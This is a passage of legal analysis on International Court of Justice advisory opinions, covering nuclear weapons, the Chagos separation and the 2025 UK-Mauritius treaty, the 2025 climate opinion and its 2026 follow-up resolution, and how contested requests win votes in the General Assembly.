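If the Assembly had used Serbia's formula in 1994 and asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was in accordance with international law, much of the 1996 opinion would have stayed the same, because the judges were already looking for a prohibition. They would still have found no comprehensive ban on the weapons and thought most uses contrary to humanitarian law. But they would have had no reason to say that no rule specifically authorises the weapons, and a Court that kept strictly to the question would have left out the duty to negotiate disarmament.

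The new wording would have mattered most in the case of a state fighting for its survival. Under the Kosovo approach, an act that no rule forbids is in accordance with the law. If the judges had thought that no rule covered survival, the nuclear powers would have won the point that the Court left undecided, though Bedjaoui, given his later comments, would probably have resisted that conclusion. But what the judges wrote is closer to saying that the law was unclear, and in that case the new wording would not have helped those powers.

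Suppose the Assembly had used the climate formula and asked what obligations states have under international law with respect to nuclear weapons. The judges could have answered mostly with points on which all fourteen agreed: the Charter's limits on force, humanitarian law and the duty to negotiate disarmament. They could have listed these duties without applying them to a state on the verge of destruction, and might have avoided the seven-to-seven vote. Schwebel could not have dismissed the passage on disarmament as a side remark. The judges would also have found it harder to leave open whether the duty to negotiate binds states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though a clear answer might have ended their unanimity.

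This agreement would have had a disadvantage for the campaigners, because a list of duties could have left out the finding that nuclear weapons are "generally" illegal to use. The drafters of the 2017 ban treaty later drew on that finding.

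## Chagos and the Diego Garcia agreement, 2017–2026

In February 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain must end its administration of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before granting Mauritius independence. Britain rejected the opinion, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty over the islands. The treaty is still not in force, because President Trump turned against it in 2026. The case was the hardest test so far of the consent principle, since Britain and Mauritius disagreed about who owned the islands and Britain had refused for years to let a court decide.

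### The islands and the base

Britain governed the Chagos Islands as part of its colony of Mauritius from 1814. In 1964 American officials told Britain that they wanted a military facility on Diego Garcia, the largest island. The Foreign Office preferred to detach the whole archipelago before Mauritius became independent. One of its memos suggested presenting this to the Mauritians as "a fait accompli", or telling them only at the last moment.

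The Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, offered to lease the islands instead of detaching them, but Britain replied that the United States would not accept a lease. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), Ramgoolam accepted detachment in principle at a meeting in London on 23 September 1965. In return, Britain offered up to £3 million and promised to give the islands back when it no longer needed the facilities. That November, Britain made the islands a separate colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory.

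Between 1967 and 1973 Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, the Chagossians, or stopped them from coming home. It evicted as many as 2,000 people, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). About 2,500 people, most of them American, now staff the Diego Garcia base, which has supported US operations from Vietnam to Afghanistan.

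### A dispute that Britain would not litigate

Mauritius tried several courts before it turned to the General Assembly. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2019) lists the attempts. In 2001 Mauritius proposed taking the dispute to the ICJ, and Britain declined. Britain's standing acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded cases brought by Commonwealth members, so in 2004 Mauritius indicated that it would leave the Commonwealth. Britain then extended the exclusion to former members. Mauritius later began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in 2015 the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction over sovereignty.

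In June 2017 the Assembly voted 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions, to ask the Court whether the United Kingdom had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius in 1968, and what followed from its continued administration of the islands. The United Kingdom's *Written Statement* (2018) argued that Mauritius had relabelled the dispute as decolonisation only after failing to get the answers it wanted elsewhere. The United States (2018) called the questions "a repackaging of Mauritius's prior sovereignty claim". It pointed out that the second question mentioned a Mauritian plan to resettle the islands, which only a sovereign could carry out.

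When Congo introduced the request on behalf of the African states, it said the purpose was to let Mauritius exercise "its full sovereignty" over the Chagos Archipelago.

The judges nevertheless voted twelve to two to answer. In the International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019), they held that the Assembly wanted guidance for its own work on decolonisation, which dated from the UN's earliest days, and had not asked them to resolve a territorial dispute. They said that they might have to rule on legal points that divided Britain and Mauritius, but that doing so would not mean they were dealing with a bilateral dispute. Even Vice-President Xue, who agreed with the opinion, wrote separately that it was "a plain fact" that the two states had been in dispute for decades.

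Donoghue thought that the Court had circumvented the consent principle, and she gave three main reasons:

- Mauritius had told the Court that a finding on decolonisation would fully dispose of the question of sovereignty. The opinion avoids that word, but it "can only mean" that Britain has to relinquish sovereignty.
- In the Western Sahara case, the answer had left Spain's existing rights alone. This one declared Britain's present conduct unlawful.
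- The Court had relied on the "broader frame of reference" of decolonisation. Any dispute that attracts enough votes in the Assembly could be said to have one, since otherwise the Assembly would not send it to the Court.

She concluded that the Court's restatement of the consent limit had become "hollow". She would have accepted a narrower opinion that explained what the law of self-determination required of colonial powers in the 1960s but did not apply that law to Britain's position today.

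Donoghue is right that the Court decided what Britain had refused to let it decide. The best defence of the majority is that the UN's interest dated from 1965 and so was not a pretext invented in 2017. In December 1965 the Assembly asked Britain not to dismember Mauritius, which was still a colony and could not have been party to a dispute between states. Several governments observed, however, that the Assembly had taken Mauritius off its decolonisation list after 1968. Donoghue's narrower answer might also have changed less than she hoped. If the judges had said that a colonial power could not detach territory without the people's free consent, every foreign ministry could have worked out what that meant for Diego Garcia.

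The Court still restates the consent limit, and did so in 2024 before rejecting Israel's objection, but if a dispute over title to territory does not trigger it, very little will. It might still stop a request about, for example, a sea boundary between two neighbours that the UN had never discussed, especially if one of them went to the General Assembly straight after the other had refused to litigate. Even then, the objecting state would have to persuade the judges to look beyond the resolution's stated purpose, which they have been reluctant to do. It would probably do better to argue for a narrow answer than to argue that the Court should decline to answer.

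### Why the separation was unlawful

To rule against Britain, the judges had to find that international law already prohibited the detachment of Chagos from Mauritius in the period from 1965 to 1968. Britain and the United States argued that no customary rule then prohibited it, and Britain added that elected Mauritian ministers had agreed to it.

The Court applied the right of peoples to self-determination. It relied heavily on resolution 1514 of 1960, the Assembly's declaration on ending colonialism, which passed by 89 votes to none with 9 abstentions. No state taking part in the vote had denied that the right existed. The Court treated the resolution as evidence of customary law. In 1996 it had declined to treat the Assembly's resolutions against nuclear weapons that way, because many states had voted against them. The Court also held that the right applies to a colony's whole territory,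 so the colonial power may detach part of it only with the free and genuine consent of the colony's people.

The ministers' agreement did not meet that standard. Britain held nearly all legislative and executive power in Mauritius at the time, and the judges did not think an agreement could be international when one side was under the other's authority.

By thirteen votes to one, the Court concluded that decolonisation had not been lawfully completed and that Britain must end its administration "as rapidly as possible". Because respecting self-determination is an obligation *erga omnes*, all UN members must cooperate in completing the process. Judge Tomka, who had voted against answering, joined the majority on both points. Only Judge Donoghue dissented, and only because Britain had not consented to the Court settling the dispute. She wrote that the events "cry out for an authoritative judicial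 pronouncement".

The Chagossians got less from the opinion than Mauritius did. The Court defined the right to self-determination by reference to the whole colony and did not treat the islanders as a separate people with their own right to choose. It left their resettlement to the General Assembly as a human rights issue.

### How the opinion gained effect

The British government stressed in a written statement of April 2019 that the opinion was "not a legally binding judgment" (Parallel Parliament, 2019). On 22 May the General Assembly voted 116 to 6 to demand that Britain withdraw within six months, but Britain did not withdraw by the deadline.

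The same resolution called on UN bodies to recognise the islands as part of Mauritius, and some did. By early 2020 the UN's world map showed the archipelago as Mauritian. In 2021 the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, stopped recognising stamps issued for the British Indian Ocean Territory. These changes did not affect the base, but they left Britain increasingly alone in treating its title as valid.

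A ruling in January 2021 did more damage to the British position. Mauritius had asked a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to draw the sea boundary between the Chagos Islands and the Maldives. The Maldives objected that the chamber could not draw that line without first deciding who owned the islands, and that Britain, which claimed them, was not a party. Under a long-standing rule, an international court may not decide a case if the rights of an absent state would be the very subject of its judgment.

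The chamber rejected the objection in three steps:

1. Although the ICJ's opinion was not binding, its legal findings were as authoritative as those in a judgment.
2. The ICJ had found that Britain had detached the islands unlawfully and must leave. Those findings have legal effect, and Mauritian sovereignty can be inferred from them.
3. Britain's continuing claim is therefore a "mere assertion", which does not prove that a live dispute exists. Britain has no legal interest that would make it a necessary party.

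Judge Bernard Oxman, whom the Maldives had appointed to the chamber, dissented. Critics of the ruling say that the chamber erased the difference between authoritative and binding findings by using an advisory opinion to dispose of the claim of a state that had consented to neither proceeding. They also say that the chamber contradicted the ICJ, which had justified giving the opinion on the ground that it was not settling a territorial dispute, by treating the opinion as having settled that dispute.

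The second complaint is hard to rebut, but it applies more to the ICJ than to the chamber. Donoghue, who opposed the opinion, read it as the chamber did, and it is hard to see how Britain could remain sovereign over islands it had a duty to stop administering. The first complaint is a stronger criticism of the chamber. The chamber could reasonably adopt the ICJ's view of the law, but it then treated Britain's disagreement as if it no longer existed. The chamber's judgment did not bind Britain, and in 2023 the chamber drew the boundary without Britain's participation.

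### What the two governments agreed in 2025

In November 2022 Britain's Conservative government opened negotiations with Mauritius on sovereignty. A Labour government finished them, and the two countries signed the treaty on 22 May 2025.

| Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- |
| Sovereignty | Mauritius is sovereign over the whole archipelago, including Diego Garcia |
| Base | Britain runs Diego Garcia for 99 years, and the parties can agree to extend this by 40 |
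| Rent | £165 million a year for three years, then £120 million a year for ten, then rising with inflation |
| Other payments | £45 million a year for 25 years for development in Mauritius, and a £40 million fund for Chagossians |
| Security | Britain controls access to Diego Garcia and can block construction in the surrounding waters, and no other foreign forces may be based on the outer islands |
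| Resettlement | Mauritius may resettle the other islands, but not Diego Garcia |

Priti Patel, the Conservative foreign affairs spokeswoman, put the agreement's cost at £35 billion in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026). The government's figure is £3.4 billion. The higher figure adds up all the payments over 99 years, including future inflation, while the government's removes inflation and gives later payments much less weight than early ones.

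Patel also complained that ministers had not adequately explained how the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which Mauritius has joined, would apply to Diego Garcia. The United States sent several nuclear-capable B-2 bombers there in 2025.

Many Chagossians objected that two governments had once again decided their future without them. On the morning of the signing, two Chagossian women born on Diego Garcia obtained a court order in London that delayed it for a few hours. In June 2025, UN human rights experts called for a new agreement, partly because this one keeps the islanders from living on Diego Garcia. Other Chagossians support the treaty as the only realistic way back to the outer islands. Stephen Doughty, the minister responsible, told Parliament that Chagossians' views were "wide and varied".

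The opponents' complaint applies to the advisory opinion too. The Court upheld the self-determination of the people of Mauritius, and the Mauritian government was free to give up resettlement on the largest island in exchange for sovereignty and rent.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The United States welcomed the deal in 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it a "historic agreement". Trump called the handover "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" in January 2026, during a quarrel with European leaders over his wish to acquire Greenland. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) also connects the American reversal with Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for offensive operations against Iran. Britain later allowed limited defensive strikes from the island.

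Trump could block ratification because Britain and the United States first have to update their 1966 agreement on the base. Officials had finalised a text, but in April 2026 Doughty told Parliament that political approval for it had become impossible to get. The implementing bill had almost passed. According to the UK Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026), the bill had gone back to the House of Lords in January with the Commons' reasons for rejecting the Lords' changes. It lapsed when the session ended that spring.

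In September Trump told the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the treaty was a "terrible deal", and Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said that Britain could not go ahead without American support. In early November Burnham and the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, whose father had offered a lease as premier in 1965, agreed to draw up a joint plan by the end of December. allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026) reports that Ramgoolam then asked the British government for assurances, after *The Economist* wrote that Burnham might reconsider sovereignty. The British government replied that its position had not changed. The treaty was still unratified at the start of December 2026.

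Ramgoolam says that Mauritius will consider every option under international law if the plan does not appear. Each has a legal obstacle. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratification, but this does not oblige Britain to ratify. Britain's acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction still excludes disputes with Commonwealth members, so Mauritius would again need Britain's consent to sue there. Mauritius could start another arbitration under the law of the sea convention, where the 2021 ruling would help it, but Britain has opted out of that procedure for disputes about military activities.

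### How much the opinion explains

Britain had discussed sovereignty with Mauritius before the Court was involved. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, reminded Parliament in April 2026 that officials had raised it at a meeting in January 2009. But those talks produced no agreement. In 2004 Britain had changed the terms on which it accepted the Court's jurisdiction to avoid being sued, so it was evidently not planning to concede sovereignty.

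The 2022 announcement of negotiations referred to "relevant legal proceedings". Policy Exchange, a British think tank, concluded that this must mean the 2019 opinion and the 2021 ruling. Labour ministers later defended the treaty on similar grounds. They argued that without a deal Mauritius was likely to win a binding judgment, which could interfere with the base's communications and with access by sea and air. Opponents replied that the legal danger was exaggerated because Britain had closed so many routes to a binding judgment. The government has not published its full legal advice, so outsiders cannot judge how worried its lawyers were.

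On this evidence, the opinion was probably necessary for the agreement, though mostly because of how others used it. Britain held out for more than three years after the Court issued it. In that time, another tribunal used the opinion to treat Mauritian sovereignty as established, which made further cases riskier for Britain. Britain also had an interest in settling because it wanted to secure the base for the long term and improve its relations with African and Asian governments, most of which supported Mauritius.

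The opinion had much less influence on the treaty's terms. The Court had told Britain to leave as rapidly as possible, but the treaty would keep it on Diego Garcia for most of a century or longer. Mauritius accepted this because it could not remove the base and wanted the rent. The Institute for Security Studies argues that by offering the lease, Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of larger powers. That seems right, but Mauritius had few alternatives. Without the lease, Britain would have had little reason to sign, and the United States even less reason to support the deal in 2025.

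## The climate opinion and its follow-up, 2023–2026

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that all states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, including those of private companies. The fourteen judges who sat agreed on every operative paragraph. The opinion is the Court's fullest account of what governments must do about a global danger that comes mainly from private activity, though it does not concern weapons. The General Assembly had requested it in 2023, at Vanuatu's initiative, in a resolution that 132 states co-sponsored and that passed without a vote. In May 2026 the Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with the United States voting against.

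### Science that the participants accepted

In the 1996 nuclear case, the International Court of Justice cited missing facts as one reason for leaving a question open. The court did not have this difficulty in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). It relied mainly on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a body created in 1988 to assess climate research, because the participants agreed that these reports were the best available science. Representatives of the panel's 195 member countries review its summaries line by line, so a government that disputed the findings before the court would have been disputing a text its own officials had reviewed.

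The panel had concluded that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming. That conclusion mattered legally because a state's duty to prevent harm becomes stricter as the evidence of danger gets stronger.

### What the climate treaties require

The Court began with the treaties, chiefly the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Under the Paris Agreement, each party writes its own climate plan and submits a new one every five years. The judges rejected some states' argument that each party could decide the content of its plan entirely for itself. The Agreement provides that each plan "will" reflect a party's "highest possible ambition", and the judges read "will" as setting a requirement.

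They also held that the parties' primary goal is to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The Agreement puts "well below 2°C" first, but the parties had moved to the lower figure in decisions of 2021 and 2023. Taken together, the parties' plans must be capable of meeting that goal.

Submitting a plan is an obligation of result, but carrying it out is an obligation of conduct, so a government that makes its best efforts does not break the Agreement by missing its target. The collective test is harder to apply because, if the plans together fall short, the opinion does not specify how much of the gap each government has to close.

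The Court rejected some participants' argument that the climate treaties had displaced all other law on the subject. It found no conflict between the treaties and the general rules, and no sign that the parties had meant to exclude those rules. Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (2025) that customary law therefore still binds the United States after January 2026, when its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect.

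### From a smelter to the atmosphere

The customary duty to prevent significant harm grew out of disputes between neighbours. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged property across the American border. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. That case is relevant to any attempt to extend the duty to AI because it concerned mines that had damaged British warships off Albania rather than pollution. In later judgments the Court required states to use all the means at their disposal to keep activities on their territory from significantly damaging another state's environment.

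Participants in the climate case generally accepted this duty, but some argued that it covers only direct cross-border harm, such as a factory polluting a river that flows into the next country. Climate change is different because it results from the accumulated emissions of every country.

The judges answered in paragraph 134. They relied on the 1996 nuclear opinion, in which the Court had confirmed an environmental duty that protects other states and "areas beyond national control". From this they concluded that the duty covers not only direct cross-border harm but also "global environmental concerns", including the climate.

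The 1996 wording supports part of the conclusion because it covers areas beyond national control. These include the high seas, where harm need not affect any neighbouring state. But the judges in 1996 mentioned the duty only in passing and did not discuss harm to which all states contribute.

In 2025 the Court dealt with that difficulty separately, holding that the duty can arise when many acts by different states and private actors add up to a significant risk, even if each act is trivial by itself and each state's share is hard to determine. This is sensible, since otherwise states could avoid the duty whenever enough of them contributed to a danger. To extend the duty to the climate, however, the judges relied on earlier rulings and did not examine how states behave or what they believe the law requires. That left them open to the accusation that they were making new law.

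### What due diligence demands

Like the duty to carry out a climate plan, the duty to prevent harm is a duty of conduct, which requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it. The effort required depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. The judges called the due diligence standard for climate change "stringent" because the risk is beyond dispute, and they divided due diligence into several elements.

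| Element | What a state must do | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Pass laws that bind public and private operators, then monitor and enforce them | The state chooses the measures, but they must aim at deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions |
| Science | Actively seek the information needed to judge the danger | A state without the resources to do this may be excused |
| Technology | Use readily available means of reducing the risk | Cost counts, and a technology with risks of its own calls for caution |
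| International standards | Take current standards into account, including some that are not binding | Their legal weight varies from case to case |
| Capability | Do more if it is richer and better organised | Limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption |
| Precaution | Act on plausible signs of danger without waiting for full certainty | None of the other elements disappears when the science is uncertain |
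| Impact assessment | Assess particularly significant projects before they go ahead | Each state decides the details in its own law |
| Notification | Inform and consult other states when an activity significantly affects the common effort | Not every activity requires it |

The judges added that whether a state has met the standard "should be determined objectively", so a government cannot settle the matter by declaring that it has done enough. But the elements do not specify a figure for any state's emissions, so two careful lawyers could apply them all to the same country and disagree about whether it had complied.

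### Co-operation without a duty to sign

The Court found a second customary duty, to co-operate in protecting the environment. It based this on the UN Charter, the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, and the many environmental treaties and declarations that call for co-operation. The two duties are linked, because states acting separately may achieve little.

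States must make sustained, good-faith efforts to reach some form of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. A government may choose how to cut its emissions but cannot present its contribution as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. The judges also treated the customary duties as a standard for deciding whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states need to agree on more.

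This is less demanding than the duty to conclude disarmament negotiations that the Court found in 1996, but it is easier to apply to a single government. Other states can ask whether that government came to the talks, made serious proposals and responded to theirs.

### Private emitters and state responsibility

Some participants argued that the emissions of private companies are not attributable to states. The International Court of Justice replied that they do not need to be, because a state's own failure to regulate can be unlawful even though emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. The judges gave fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies as examples of areas where a state might fail in this way. Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread".

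Suppose that a storm surge destroys the coastal road of an island state, and the island wants compensation from a large emitter. It would have to show three things:

1. The emitter broke one of its duties, for example by leaving its power stations unregulated. This is enough to make it responsible and to oblige it to stop, even without proof of damage.
2. Climate change contributed to the surge. Here the island can often rely on scientific evidence.
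3. There is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the emitter's breach and the damage to the road.

The last step, proving causation, is the hardest. Some participants had said that causation is impossible to prove for climate damage, and others that courts should presume it. The judges rejected both views and left it to be decided case by case. They observed that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to emissions, and that an injured state may pursue one responsible state without pursuing them all. But only the breach is unlawful, so the island would presumably have to work out how much of a state's emissions proper regulation would have prevented, and the Court did not explain how.

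Because these duties are *erga omnes*, a state that has suffered no damage can demand that another state stop a violation and compensate those it has injured. The state making the demand cannot claim compensation for itself, and it still needs the other state's consent to sue before the Court. According to Foster, scholars regard this as the first time the Court has accepted that any state may invoke responsibility for the breach of such a duty.

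### Complaints that the opinion is too vague

Judges Bhandari and Cleveland voted for the opinion but wanted their colleagues to be blunter about fossil fuels. In a joint declaration quoted by Foster, they wrote that global fossil fuel production is "on a collision course" with the scientific consensus. Pelliconi (2026), in *Protecting States, Not People*, notes dissatisfaction with how briefly the Court treated some matters and focuses on people displaced by climate change.

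The largest gap is that the judges did not say when the duties began, and a great deal of money could depend on the date. About 42 percent of humanity's cumulative emissions up to 2019 occurred from 1990 onwards, so if the duties arose around then, most historical emissions broke no rule. Developed countries produced 57 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4 percent. *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses how to divide responsibility in practice.

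These complaints describe the opinion accurately. But no treaty sets each country's fair share of emissions, so the judges would have been legislating if they had invented one, and they would probably have lost their unanimity.

### Complaints that the Court went too far

The American delegate gave the fullest version of this criticism to the General Assembly in May 2026, in a debate recorded in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). The United States said it was "legally wrong" to claim that states must prevent harm to the global climate as a whole, and that such a rule would interfere with their sovereign right to set energy policy. It also said that the climate treaties are the only source of a state's climate obligations.

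The first objection is the strongest, because the judges moved so quickly from cross-border harm to global harm. The argument about sovereignty is weaker, because any duty to prevent harm limits what a state may do at home, as the 1941 Trail Smelter award against Canada did, and due diligence leaves governments to choose their own measures. The claim about the treaties is the least convincing. The treaties don't exclude other law, and several states declared when they joined that the general rules on responsibility would continue to apply. On the American view, a state could also end all its climate obligations by leaving the treaties.

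### The resolution of May 2026

Vanuatu and its partners held eleven rounds of consultations over four months on a resolution to follow up the opinion. *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), a report in the Italian news magazine Internazionale, says that the United States organised a pressure campaign to make Vanuatu withdraw the resolution. Vanuatu went ahead, but the American delegate acknowledged that the sponsors had moderated the text in some respects after states raised concerns.

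On 20 May 2026 a group of mostly oil-producing states proposed four amendments, and the UN General Assembly rejected all of them. The Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) gives the final tally.

| Vote on 20 May 2026 | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two amendments on finance and energy, taken together | 53 | 91 | 20 |
| Delete the follow-up item from a future agenda | 33 | 100 | 23 |
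| Replace obligations "as identified by" the Court with a weaker phrase | 34 | 97 | 26 |
| The resolution as a whole | 141 | 8 | 28 |

The finance amendment did better than the others partly because it addressed a legitimate complaint. Algeria objected that the operative text stressed cutting emissions but left out rich countries' duty to fund help for poorer ones, which the Court had also affirmed. China co-sponsored that amendment and then voted for the resolution. The small island states said they shared many of the amendments' goals, but they opposed every amendment because they did not want to reopen the compromise.

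Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against the resolution. India, Türkiye, Nigeria and South Africa were among those that abstained. Britain and France voted in favour, as did every EU member except Czechia, which abstained. The American campaign therefore won over very few governments, but it helped end the consensus of 2023, which had let the Assembly request the opinion without committing governments to accept it.

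Resolution 80/263 (the number given in Le Moli, 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*) welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, it calls on all states to comply with their climate obligations and asks the Secretary-General to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance. The Assembly will return to the subject in 2028. Saudi Arabia objected that a non-binding opinion cannot be the basis for a follow-up mechanism. This overstates the problem, since the Assembly has followed up the nuclear opinion every year since 1996. The United States, however, said it knew of no precedent for the report on compliance.

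### First uses in courts and at the International Law Commission

Judges began to cite the opinion within months. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights referred to it in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. The court held that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil before it approves extraction, but found no violation by Norway. Internazionale reports that a Dutch court also cited the opinion when it found that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The claimants there relied mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights, which already bound the Dutch government, so the opinion probably strengthened the ruling more than it decided the outcome. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the Assembly's resolution will become a reference point in later lawsuits.

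The opinion is also likely to matter at the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that sets out existing law and proposes improvements. The judges relied on the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility throughout the second half of the opinion. In spring 2025, shortly before the Court answered, the Commission began a project on due diligence across international law, not only environmental law. It can draw on the Court's list of the elements of due diligence, which is one of the most detailed judicial accounts available. Such projects usually take several years and governments comment on the drafts, so the states that rejected the Court's reading in May 2026 can contest it again there.

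## How contested requests win a vote in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion with the votes of well under half its members, because abstentions do not count. Most sponsors of contested requests have won this way, over the objections of powerful states. Vanuatu instead negotiated its climate request until no government asked for a vote. That took years and gave the request much broader support, but the agreement among governments did not last after the Court gave its opinion.

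### Why abstentions decide the outcome

An ordinary resolution passes if more members vote for it than against it, provided that a majority of members are present. Under the Assembly's rules, members that abstain count as not voting.

Serbia's request about Kosovo passed in October 2008 with the votes of 77 of the 192 members, or 40 percent. Six voted against, 74 abstained and 35 did not vote. If 71 of the abstaining states had voted no, the vote would have tied and the request would have failed. Turkey, which had recognised Kosovo, chose not to vote because it did not want to challenge Serbia's right to go to the Court. Liberia's delegate reported a problem with her voting equipment and learned that her country was on the list of members in arrears, according to the United Nations' *Backing Request by Serbia, General Assembly Decides to Seek International Court* (2008).

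Sponsors therefore don't have to convert doubtful governments. They only need to keep them from voting no.

### When a request might need two-thirds

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of those voting on "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security. Governments have never settled whether this rule covers a request to the Court about a security matter. In 1946 the Assembly confirmed its president's ruling that a proposed request connected with South Africa's treatment of Indians needed a two-thirds majority. In 1949 a later president ruled that a request about South West Africa was procedural and needed only a simple majority. Neither ruling affected the result, since the 1946 proposal did not win even a simple majority and the 1949 request won more than two-thirds.

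The two-thirds rule would have defeated the nuclear weapons request in 1994, when the General Assembly voted 78 to 43 for it, three votes short of the threshold. The Assembly treated the request as adopted anyway.

The text of Article 18 better supports a simple majority, because it requires two-thirds for recommendations on peace and security, and a request only asks a question. The Court said in 2004 that a request is not in itself a recommendation, when it considered whether the Assembly could ask about a conflict that the Security Council was also handling. There is still a reasonable case for two-thirds, since nuclear weapons are a matter of peace and security. The Assembly can also add to Article 18's list of questions that need two-thirds, and can do so by simple majority. It did this in 1961 for the question of who should represent China. In 1970 the Assembly voted 51 to 49 in favor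 of seating Beijing, which was not enough. A government that would rather abstain on a request to the Court could help block it less conspicuously by voting to require two-thirds.

Opponents would have to raise a procedural objection in New York, before the vote, because since 1971 the Court has presumed that a resolution is valid if the Assembly's president has declared it adopted under the rules. In 2003 Israel made another procedural objection. It argued that the Assembly could not use an emergency session to ask about its West Bank barrier, because nobody had proposed a request in the Security Council and the Council had just agreed unanimously on a peace plan (United Nations, 2003). The Court also rejected this objection, because of the earlier American veto in the Council.

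### The votes and the coalitions behind them

| Request | For | Against | Abstaining | Main sponsor | Main opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel's barrier, December 2003 | 90 | 8 | 74 | Arab Group | Israel, United States, Australia |
| Kosovo, October 2008 | 77 | 6 | 74 | Serbia | United States, Albania |
| Chagos, June 2017 | 94 | 15 | 65 | African Group, for Mauritius | Britain, United States, Australia |
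| Israel's occupation, December 2022 | 87 | 26 | 53 | Arab and other states, for Palestine | Israel, United States, Britain, Germany |
| Climate, March 2023 | No vote | No vote | No vote | Vanuatu and 17 others | None formally; the United States voiced doubts |
| Aid to the Palestinian territories, December 2024 | 137 | 12 | 22 | Norway | Israel, United States, Argentina, Hungary |

The United States voted against all five contested requests, but each passed with more than two-thirds of the votes cast. Only the 2024 request had the support of more than half the UN's members.

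The Non-Aligned Movement provided much of the support for the request about Israel's barrier. Malaysia spoke for the movement, and South Africa told the Assembly that the Namibia opinion had been a turning point in Namibia's struggle for independence. But the movement cannot get all its members to vote for a request. Uganda, which called itself a firm supporter of the Palestinian cause, abstained because it thought going to the Court was "forum shopping" when a peace process already existed.

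Mauritius had a more disciplined coalition. The African Group sponsored its request, southern African governments promised their votes, and the Non-Aligned Movement had endorsed its claim at a summit in 2016. Mauritius had also delayed the vote to allow three rounds of talks with Britain, which made it harder to argue that Mauritius had not tried to negotiate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Seeking International Court’s Advisory Opinion* records that India shared the security concerns about the Indian Ocean but voted yes because it opposed colonialism. El Salvador, which had no stake in the islands, said of small states like itself, "It is international law that protects us." But Chile refused to associate itself with the Non-Aligned statement and abstained, as did Indonesia.

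Serbia had no comparable bloc, so it presented the vote as a matter of procedure. Its foreign minister, Vuk Jeremić, called the draft the "lowest common denominator" of members' positions and defended the right of any state to put a simple question to the Court. Governments could therefore vote yes without taking Serbia's side. Panama voted yes but said that its vote would not affect any decision to recognise Kosovo. Serbia also won the votes of Cyprus, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain, the five EU members that had not recognised Kosovo.

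The two recent requests on Israel show how much the sponsor and the question can matter. In 2022, 87 states voted to ask the Court whether the occupation itself was lawful. Two years later, Norway's request about Israel's duties towards the UN and aid organisations won 50 more votes. The narrower question, which concerned the UN's own staff and premises, surely helped, as did the war in Gaza and the Court's opinion of July 2024. The votes alone do not show which of these counted most.

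### Why European governments abstain

In October 2003 the European Union introduced a resolution demanding that Israel stop building the barrier in occupied territory and remove what it had built. Seven weeks later, EU members abstained in the vote on asking the Court about the same barrier. They considered the request legally questionable and thought it would work against political dialogue, according to Arab News' *UN Seeks ICJ Ruling on Wall*. Russia abstained for a similar reason, adding that a study of the barrier's legal consequences would suggest that the world had accepted it. Turkey voted yes, arguing that political and legal processes can run at the same time.

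Britain and France abstained on the Kosovo request although both had recognised Kosovo. Britain said Serbia's motive was political and complained that the Assembly had hardly debated the text. France thought an opinion would not calm tensions. On the Chagos request, Germany said its abstention expressed no legal view, and Sweden wanted to keep the Court's advisory work separate from lawsuits between states. Canada said the request circumvented the need for consent.

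These objections are serious, and some of them, as stated, would justify a no vote. But abstaining is easier for a government that presents itself as a friend of the Court. Britain reminded the Assembly in 2008 that it was one of only 65 states that accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so voting to keep a question from the judges would have looked awkward. Abstaining also avoids offending an ally on either side. But it helps the sponsors win, usually with a question that the abstaining governments did little to shape.

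### Pressure on smaller states

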